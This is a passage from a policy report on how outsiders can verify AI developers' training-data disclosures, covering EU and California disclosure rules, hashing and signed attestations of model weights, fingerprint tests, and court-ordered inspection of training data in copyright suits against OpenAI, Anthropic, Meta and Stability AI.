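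Training compute depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of text, so small developers can train on enormous amounts of text. By the formula in the Commission's guidelines (6 × parameters × tokens), training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on the same text takes 135 times as much, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but both providers would tick the same box for the amount of text in their public summaries.

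The top band has no upper limit, so a provider that used 12 trillion tokens and one that used 100 trillion can both truthfully give the same answer. In the middle band, the largest dataset can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Providers are unlikely to get such a broad answer wrong, and a verifier who later found a precise token count would rarely find that it contradicted the answer. Providers may give more detail, but only Bria gave a precise figure among the 11, writing "up to 19.2 billion tokens".

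### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems made available to Californians since January 2022, including free ones, whatever the developer's size. Developers must post documentation covering twelve topics. Some of these overlap with the EU template, such as the time of collection and the use of synthetic data. Others nominally go further, requiring developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets, state whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and give the dates when they first used them. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how detailed it must be.

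*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compares the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, both posted in January 2026. Anthropic addressed each topic and explained that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, while OpenAI wrote a short summary that did not explain how it collects them. Neither company named a dataset, according to Goodwin. OpenAI wrote that its data includes "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain, which is true of almost any large collection of web pages.

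OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" and the start of data collection as approximately 2018. But in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the collection period for crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, which starts before the company was founded in 2015. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older archives that somebody else crawled, but OpenAI gives none in either document. Readers can find such discrepancies by comparing public filings, but they need the company's records to resolve them.

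xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In court papers quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product, which help people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech group's brief to the appeals court, which argues that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

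In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), the court had not published a decision as of 28 November and developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions.

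xAI's trade-secret argument would be more persuasive if the law required dataset names or proportions. The company has published a California disclosure that lists only broad groups of sources. Maynard reports that in its EU summary for Grok 4.5, xAI also answered "yes" for public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data. It is hard to see what a competitor would learn from either document.

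### Checking a statement about Common Crawl

OpenAI lists the large public datasets used for GPT-6 Astra in a single sentence: the training data "includes text from Common Crawl". Common Crawl is a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008 and regularly publishes a new snapshot of billions of them. Providers do not have to list the domains in these snapshots, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset and requires a domain list only for the provider's own crawling.

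Suppose a newspaper published an article in March 2024 and wants to know whether OpenAI trained on it. OpenAI's sentence would be true whether the company used every Common Crawl snapshot or just one from 2019, so the newspaper cannot even tell whether the article existed when Common Crawl collected the pages.

If OpenAI named the Common Crawl snapshots it used, a newspaper could look up its own web address in Common Crawl's public index and see whether those snapshots contain a particular article. The AI Accountability Lab wants providers to name the version for this reason. But developers often use only part of a snapshot. Common Crawl splits each one into tens of thousands of files, and the index shows which file holds which page. If OpenAI also listed the files it used, the newspaper could check whether the one containing its article was among them.

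Hashes of those files would commit OpenAI to their exact contents. Anyone could compare them with hashes of Common Crawl's own copies, and if they matched, OpenAI could not later claim that its copy of the file was different and contained no article.

Even then, the newspaper would know only that the article was in the raw material. Developers throw away most raw web text because it is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. A filter log would record whether the developer kept each page and, if not, which rule removed it. The log would also help check whether developers honor opt-outs. OpenAI states that it takes steps to apply websites' instructions to GPTBot when it uses public web datasets. If the newspaper had blocked GPTBot before OpenAI prepared the data, the log should show that OpenAI removed the newspaper's pages.

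An auditor could test the filter log by running OpenAI's filter code on a few hundred randomly chosen raw files from Common Crawl and comparing the results with the log. Most filtering is ordinary data processing, so unlike a training run, it should give the same output when repeated with the same files, code and settings. Filters that use an AI model to judge quality might give slightly different results on borderline pages, but that would not explain a mismatch on thousands of pages from one newspaper. OpenAI would probably regard the filter code as a trade secret, so the auditor would have to keep it confidential.

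OpenAI could also commit to the filtered dataset without publishing it. It would build a Merkle tree with one entry for each page it kept, adding random characters to each entry, and publish the root before training. If the newspaper later asked about its article, OpenAI could reveal that entry to prove the article was in the set. The root would not reveal the other pages or their proportions, so the Commission's reason for keeping the template minimal would not apply. OpenAI also could not quietly remove the article from the committed set after a complaint.

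Proving that an article is absent takes more work. OpenAI would have to sort the entries by web address before building the tree. It could then show the two neighbouring entries that the article would have fallen between. The verifier would need some assurance that the whole list was in order, since OpenAI could otherwise have put the article elsewhere in it. The proof would also cover only that web address. Another site may have copied the article, and if the copy differs by even one comma, its hash will not match.

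A commitment would not reveal data that OpenAI never listed, such as a collection of pirated books. A verifier might notice if the committed set held 12 trillion tokens and the training log recorded 15 trillion. But developers often train on their best data more than once, which could explain the difference. A developer that wanted to hide the books could also leave them out of the log.

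## Tying a regulatory filing to particular model weights

Public summaries of training data identify a model by name, which can leave readers unsure which weights a filing covers. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was offering to its paying users. The lab's evaluation, *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), notes that GPT-5.6 Terra had no summary either. Both summaries were still missing when the lab did a later count.

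The lab could not tell whether OpenAI had broken the rules. If Sol derives from Luna, OpenAI may not need to publish a separate summary, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. OpenAI's training records would show how the two are related, but outsiders can see only the models' names.

### One name, many sets of weights

In its template, the European Commission asks for a "unique identifier" and gives "Llama 3.1-405B" as an example. Meta released several sets of weights under that name, each with a different hash, including the pre-trained base model, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a copy stored at lower numerical precision.

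A single filing can cover many models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is for "the Gemini 3 Pro family of models" and names seven others derived from Gemini 3 Pro, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The list is introduced with "such as", so it may be incomplete. Google gives one release date, November 2025, although the template asks for the date of each version. A separate Google filing with the same title covers Gemma 4 models of several sizes, which cannot share a file of weights. Readers can also disagree about what a filing covers. The AI Accountability Lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models without a summary, but Google names it in the Gemini filing.

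EU rules allow some of this grouping. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats anything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model. Several versions can share a summary if its content would be identical for each. A provider that trains a released model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September 2026, applies to the model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it covers weights that did not exist on that date.

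Two versions can also be in use under one name at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an update of 6 August, explains that ChatGPT had switched to new versions of Sol and Luna while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still ran the old ones. OpenAI calls them the July and August versions in the report, but customers see both under the same names, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. On one test of predicting which proteins bind, the July version of Sol scored 7.6% and the August version 5.27%. The cybersecurity results in the same report come from "near-final, representative checkpoints", not from the weights OpenAI released. Readers have to trust OpenAI's statement that it added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the release.

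### When a modified model needs its own filing

When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission treats the second company as a provider, with its own filings to make, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission considers the change significant if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

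For an original trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company would have to train a model of that size on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach the one-third threshold. That threshold is higher than the 10^25 FLOP at which a new model is presumed to carry systemic risk, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama and still have nothing to file. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the threshold as quite high, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach it for now.

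If a company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model carries systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

The fallback is much stricter for large models. A company that continues Llama's training on 3 trillion tokens uses about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well under the limit based on Meta's published compute total, but more than twice the fallback limit that would apply if Meta had kept the total secret and nobody could estimate it. The company therefore benefits from having a compute figure for the original model, especially a high one.

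A company that crosses the limit must document only its own modification and the data it used, and its summary must name the original model. If the original carried systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the company must notify the Commission. Anyone who wants the full history has to follow the model names from one filing to the next, and the original developer may since have changed the weights its model's name refers to.

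### Signing a statement about the weights

A hash would identify the weights exactly. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers, has a "Model authenticity" field in which the provider gives evidence, "where available", such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", or a web address if it offers the model as a service. The web address shows where customers reach the model but doesn't identify the weights running there. Officials can ask for this field, but companies that build on the model do not receive it.

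Tan and colleagues describe a stronger link, in which a developer signs its claims together with the hash of the weights. They designed it for organisations that need to decide whether a downloaded model is safe to load, but a provider could use the same structure for a regulatory filing:

1. The provider hashes the weights. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, spread over many files, so the provider would hash each file, list the hashes and then hash the list.
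2. It writes a statement with that final hash as its subject. The statement contains the claims about compute, data and dates, and a hash of the filing itself.
3. It signs the statement. Tan and colleagues use Sigstore, a free service for signing software, and a standard format called in-toto.
4. It gives the signed statement to the regulator with the filing.
5. A verifier who has the weights recomputes both hashes and checks the signature.

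The provider cannot then move the statement to a different model, which it could easily do if the filing contained only a name. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that checks such statements before a model enters a company's systems. The gate also scans the files for malicious code, and it admits, quarantines or blocks the model. Their position paper gives one worked example, in which the gate quarantines an unsigned model from a public website. They plan to measure delays and false alarms but have not yet published results.

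In its developers' tests, *AIBoMGen*, the prototype platform that runs a training job and signs the record itself, took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average to produce the signed record, however long the training lasted. The developers trained small models on a single computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card. Training ran for 5 to 100 passes through the data and took from 13 seconds to almost 4 minutes. Producing the record took about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% for the longest.

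Hashing takes longer for bigger files, so these timings do not apply directly to large models. But at 1 gigabyte per second, hashing all of Llama's weights would take less than 14 minutes, a trivial addition to months of training. The bigger drawback is that, to stop engineers from tampering with the record, the platform runs only approved training workflows in one software framework, TensorFlow, and accepts no custom code. Developers of frontier models write their own training code and change it constantly. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a consumer protection agency could back such a platform, but the agency would have to approve all that code or find another way to isolate it.

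### Where the link breaks

Customers who only send text to an interface and get text back have no weights to hash. Even a regulator with a copy of the weights that matched the filing would not know whether the provider's servers were running the same file.

Even when a provider is honest, a filing can stop matching the deployed weights because the model has been updated. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that it is "continually iterating" on its models. A signed statement about the July version of Sol does not cover the August version. Signing a new statement for each release would take very little work, and a public register of those statements would at least show how many versions had been released under the same name.

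The provider can also attach a false history to the right weights. Suppose a company copies another developer's published model, trains it a little further and signs a statement that it trained the result from scratch. Checking the hash and signature cannot reveal this, and a neutral platform such as *AIBoMGen* may not detect it either. The platform hashes the starting model an engineer submits, but if the engineer has already changed one weight, the hash will not match the published original. To discover the copying, a verifier has to examine the weights or check that the recorded run produced them.

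### Testing what an interface serves

Researchers have developed statistical tests for customers who can use a model only through an interface. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts many times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the declared weights. Language models choose words partly at random, so even identical copies can give different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore checks whether answers from different collections differ more than answers from the same collection do, where each collection holds all the answers from one source.

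Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision. More samples would raise that rate. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. False alarms alone would account for only one or two of those mismatches.

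A mismatch does not show that anyone cheated, because a hidden instruction to the model, a safety filter or a different randomness setting can also change the answers. OpenAI gives users a slider for how much effort Sol spends on a response, so a tester would have to compare answers produced under the same settings.

A provider could also evade the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests using only text are weak against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for some requests, or that recognises test questions and answers them with the declared model. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigns to each word are more reliable, but many providers do not reveal the probabilities.

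For a closed model, the regulator would also need reference answers from the hashed weights. The provider could run those weights under supervision while the regulator records thousands of answers to secret prompts. The regulator could later send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A verifier with access to the weights can look for a fingerprint, a statistical pattern suggesting that one model descends from another. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint should survive further training.

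*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. An engineer can shuffle them, together with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, their units should match no better in their actual order than after a random shuffle. The test compares the match in the actual order with the matches after many shuffles. If the actual order gives a better match than all of 999 shuffles, the probability of that result for two models that started separately is 1 in 1,000.

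Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A company that copied a model could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before release, so the researchers developed a second test that first matches the corresponding units in the two models. This test also works when the architecture has been changed, but it does not give an exact probability of a false alarm.

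In *AWM* (2025), Zeng, Chen and colleagues report a fingerprint that made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models and takes less than 30 seconds to compute on one graphics card. With 90 unrelated pairs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be around 3%. Neither method would reveal distillation into a model that started from random weights, because the new model copies the old one's answers, not its weights.

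### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

An accusation against Huawei shows why the error rate of a fingerprint matters. On 30 June 2025, the company released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. The model has 72 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, which Yoon, Chun and colleagues also published as *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). They concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by expanding Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and training it further.

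Their method measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. This gives a series of numbers from the first layer to the last, which they compared with the same series for other models. The correlation between Pangu's series and Qwen's was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The accusers also pointed to similar patterns in some smaller sets of parameters, and to copyright notices naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

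Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had continued training another company's model. It said that the architecture was its own design and that some code drew on open-source projects whose licences required the notices. That plausibly explains the notices, since companies often reuse code without reusing weights. Pangu's defenders on GitHub disputed the fingerprint, reporting that the same method gave similarly high scores for other pairs of models, including Qwen and models from the Chinese company Baichuan. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then supported the accusation, but nobody could confirm the writer's identity.

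The defenders' objection is strong. Weights in many language models vary more in some layers than in others, and if unrelated models follow a similar trend, they will correlate highly without any copying. A score of 0.927 means little until someone has measured how often unrelated pairs score as high. The accusers did not measure this false-alarm rate on a large set of models. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can apply a better-calibrated test.

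Under the EU's one-third rule, Huawei would probably have been Pangu's provider whether or not it had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, as HonestAGI alleged. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP with 16 billion active parameters. Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens for Qwen 2.5, or about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model. Huawei's compute would therefore be about 80% of the original model's, far above a third. But if the accusation were true, Huawei would have to name Qwen in its summary and add Qwen's compute to its own total. HonestAGI also accused Huawei of exaggerating its investment in training, so the 13 trillion figure was also in dispute.

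Huawei's denial would have been more persuasive with checkpoints from the start of the training run. If Pangu began as random weights, the earliest checkpoints should not resemble Qwen, whereas a copy would resemble Qwen most closely at the beginning. A verifier would still have to check that training from those checkpoints produced the weights Huawei released.

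## Court-ordered inspection of training data in copyright cases

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders their closest look at developers' real training records. Lawyers and experts for newspapers and authors have searched OpenAI's training data, gone through Meta's download logs and questioned employees under oath.

### Discovery and its limits

Before an American civil trial, each side can collect evidence from the other in a stage called discovery. A plaintiff suing a company can demand documents, send written questions that the company must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person in depositions. If the company refuses, the plaintiff can ask a judge to compel it. A company that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep risks penalties. In serious cases, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

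Discovery requests must be relevant and proportionate to the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the Llama models, the plaintiffs wanted Meta to search the email of everyone who worked on AI there, a group they put at a thousand people and Meta put at two thousand. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused and limited the search to 15 people, so what the plaintiffs could find depended on whether they had picked the right employees.

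Training data is too large to copy and hand over, and developers treat it as a trade secret. Courts issue a protective order that limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. An inspection protocol then sets the rules for examining the data on the developer's equipment.

### A secured room for OpenAI's data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the Daily News and several other papers followed. In October 2024 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved an inspection protocol that the parties had negotiated, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). OpenAI provides a laptop in a locked room, at its San Francisco offices or another place it chooses, connected to a computer that holds the data. A README file lists what is there. The main rules are:

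- **People.** Only those cleared for "attorneys' eyes only" material may look, which generally rules out a newspaper's own editors. OpenAI gets their names five business days ahead, and they show photo identification and sign a log each day.
- **Equipment.** Nobody may bring in a phone, camera or drive. OpenAI staff may watch from outside the room to check that nobody is copying data.
- **Software.** The experts can ask for their own search tools, normally with seven days' notice, and OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse.
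- **Notes.** The experts may write down file names, file sizes and numbers of matches, but may not copy the training data itself.
- **Copies.** To take a passage away for use in court, they save it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name, path and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to supply it or object.

Microsoft accepted a similar arrangement for its own data in the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

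A common way to search training data for an article is to cut the article into overlapping runs of words and look for those. Searching for the article's hash is unreliable because developers strip out menus, advertisements and formatting before training. An 800-word article contains 789 different runs of 12 words. If a training file contains 780 of them, it almost certainly includes a copy of the article, while 20 would suggest that somebody quoted it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. At 800 words each, those works would contain about 8.5 billion runs, which explains why the lawyers wanted their programs to run day and night. The protocol requires OpenAI to make a reasonable effort to allow this.

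The biggest weakness is that OpenAI decides what goes on the computer. The protocol defines training data as "data used to train relevant OpenAI LLMs", and OpenAI compiles the directory. The plaintiffs can ask for more, but only for data they learned about in some other way. The protocol does not require OpenAI to show that the files match those it used to train a particular model.

### The loss of November 2024

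OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on its servers, for the searches. The newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours on the work from 1 November, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the machines.

In the New York Times copyright lawsuit, OpenAI recovered most of the deleted data, but without the folder structure and file names. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (Wiggers, 2024) quotes a letter in which the newspapers' lawyers told the court that the recovered data "cannot be used to determine where" OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles to build its models. The lawyers had to repeat the work. They also wrote that they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. According to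 the updated version of the article, OpenAI denied losing any evidence and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the plaintiffs had requested.

Nobody alleged that the underlying training data was gone, so the damage was mostly lost time and money. But the newspapers' experts were storing their results on a machine that the opposing party controlled. If they had recorded each result file's name, folder and hash in their notes, which the protocol lets them take away, they could have matched the recovered files to their old names.

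### Twenty million conversations

The parties fought for much of the next year over ChatGPT's responses to users. The newspapers wanted to know how often those responses reproduced their articles, but OpenAI routinely deleted conversations when users asked it to. In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

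In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the preservation order was unprecedented and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He reasoned that some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In October the parties agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve user data, with some exceptions, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

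By then the parties were arguing about a sample of 20 million conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the whole sample to the newspapers and to the authors suing in related cases. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, she was puzzled about why the company had paid to de-identify all 20 million if it never meant to produce them. OpenAI (2025) objected again on privacy grounds in December, and Judge Stein rejected the objection the following month. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

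Output logs are useful for showing harm to the newspapers, but they are weak evidence of what is in the training data. ChatGPT can fetch a web page while answering, so an article in its reply may not have been in the training set. A model can also learn from a book without repeating it. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the Northern District of California noted that even prompts designed to extract training data got no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama.

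Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* covers the newspapers' opposition to the companies' motions. The judge had not ruled by early November 2026, almost three years after the Times sued.

### Pirated libraries at Anthropic

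Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed in 2024, revealed more than Anthropic's public disclosure in California, which names no datasets. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site, and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror.

In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. For a strong claim, the authors therefore needed to show only that Anthropic had downloaded and kept the pirated files, not which version of Claude was trained on which book.

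The quality of the catalogues then affected which owners could sue together. The judge allowed a class action, a single suit on behalf of many owners, for books from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, whose catalogues helped the lawyers identify the works. He refused one for Books3, an older pirated collection whose files were harder to match to titles and owners. To qualify for the settlement, a book also needed a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. The lawyers applied these rules and removed duplicates, which reduced the seven million files to about 482,000 books.

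Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a copyright case over pirated books. A new judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, by which time copyright owners had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments, of about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

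### Meta's downloads

Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in July 2023. For more than a year, the little they learned about how Meta obtained its books suggested that it had not torrented them. Torrenting means sharing large files through BitTorrent, whose users download pieces from one another and usually upload pieces at the same time, so a company that torrents a pirated book may also distribute it. In January 2025 the Northern District of California let the authors add claims about torrenting. It accepted that they had not delayed unduly, because the earlier reference to torrenting in the evidence had indicated that Meta was not doing it.

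The authors then asked for the records a torrent program leaves behind. The court's later discovery order lists file names, sizes and dates, settings, bandwidth logs, and cloud invoices from Amazon Web Services. The authors' expert analysed the logs Meta produced and considered them informative but incomplete for late 2022, when Meta first torrented LibGen.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. The plaintiffs can't appeal yet because he decided in July 2026 to wait until the question could be appealed alongside other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The claims about distribution by BitTorrent are still pending.

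In August 2026 the authors suing Meta questioned James Beldock, whom Meta had chosen to testify on its behalf about torrenting. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), from a website that tracks these cases, summarises 106 pages of his testimony. An engineer's notebook showed that the engineer had directly downloaded about 7 million LibGen files in 2023. Meta knew that the leaders of its research lab had approved LibGen, but not which individuals had done so. It also didn't know how much data it had uploaded. Its expert planned to estimate this from Amazon's bills and server logs, so another company's invoices may be some of the best evidence of what Meta's own machines did.

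On 19 October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided, alone or as a group, to download the plaintiffs' works from pirate libraries or to use BitTorrent. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted in July 2023, and what it did with downloaded works that it never used for training, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). At 5 megabytes a file, the deleted data would be about 1.8 million files. The plaintiffs were still trying to find out where it came from more than three years after Meta deleted it.

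Plaintiffs in related cases also wanted to know how OpenAI and Anthropic had torrented their data, to test Meta's argument that uploading is an unavoidable part of downloading. A magistrate judge refused the request, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

### Where Stability AI trained its model

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Under British law, the copying infringed copyright only if Stability had done it in the UK.

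Stability tried early on to have Getty's training claim thrown out for lack of evidence that any training had happened in the UK (DLA Piper, 2025). The court let the claim go to trial, but Getty abandoned it in June 2025, shortly before closing arguments. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records Getty's acknowledgement that there was "no evidence" of training or development in the UK. Getty needed evidence of where the computers were, such as cloud invoices that named a British data centre, and even a complete list of the training images would not have provided that.

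Getty then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK, and the High Court rejected this too. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### What an expert can establish

An expert with access to the files can show beyond reasonable dispute that they contain a work, and can often identify the source of the copy. LibGen's catalogue lists a hash for every file, so if a developer kept the original download, its hash should match an entry. Other pirate libraries carry identical files, so a match may not show which site the developer used. If the developer kept only plain text, the expert can look for scanning errors or notes the uploader added.

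Failing to find a work in the inspected data proves much less than finding it. The work may have been in a folder the developer did not provide, or in data the developer deleted before the case. That deletion may have been lawful, because a company's general duty to preserve evidence starts only when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

Linking a work to a particular model is harder still, since developers filter and sample their data differently for each model. Beldock testified that Meta's internal catalogue listed Anna's Archive, another pirate library, as approved for Llama 4 as of January 2025. The listing is good evidence that Meta allowed the data to be used, but an expert would need the training run's settings and data logs to show that Meta actually trained the model on it.

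Court-ordered inspection is slow and expensive. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024. An individual illustrator could hardly afford that, except through a class action. The experts' findings also stay largely confidential, so another author with the same question may have to sue as well.

### Disputes that hashes would have shortened

Some of these disputes would have been much shorter if the developer had hashed every file on acquiring it and recorded a hash of the final dataset in the log of each training run.

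| Dispute | What the hashes would have shown | What would have stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the files in OpenAI's secured room are the ones it trained on | Whether they match the dataset named in each run's log | Whether the log is true, and whether there were other runs |
| What Meta deleted in July 2023 | Which files matched entries in a pirate library's catalogue | How Meta got them and what it did with them |
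| Which books Anthropic downloaded | Which catalogue entries the files matched | Who owns each copyright |
| How much Meta uploaded | Nothing | The amount, which depends on network logs and bills |
| Where Stability trained its model | Nothing | The location of the computers |
| Whether training is fair use | Nothing | The whole question |

The hashes in OpenAI's case would be far more convincing if OpenAI had published a commitment to them before the Times sued than if it first produced them during the lawsuit.

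Developers have little reason to make lists of hashes voluntarily, because plaintiffs could demand them in discovery and a jury would easily understand a list that matched LibGen's catalogue. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so a developer that suspects its data contains pirated books may prefer not to find out which ones.

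## Showing records to a regulator under confidentiality

A regulator can demand training records without suing anyone. The EU's AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Developers will also hand over material they would never publish, provided the regulator has to keep it secret. In the same weeks as the AI Office's requests, Anthropic voluntarily let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data, and kept the right to redact parts of what METR published.

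### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, ask a provider for the technical documentation the provider must keep and any other information needed to judge its compliance. The Commission must give the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

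Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that misleads it deliberately or carelessly. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to answer, though Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that it would first send a second request.

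If a provider claims that it used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the AI Office could use Article 91 to request its scheduler logs and cloud invoices. But neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions searching offices or data centres, so the provider decides which files answer the request. A false answer risks a fine only if officials have some way to discover that it is false.

In return, Article 78 obliges the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. But an official who has deleted a log can't tell whether the version a provider produces two years later is the same one. Keeping the log's hash would solve this.

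### The first requests

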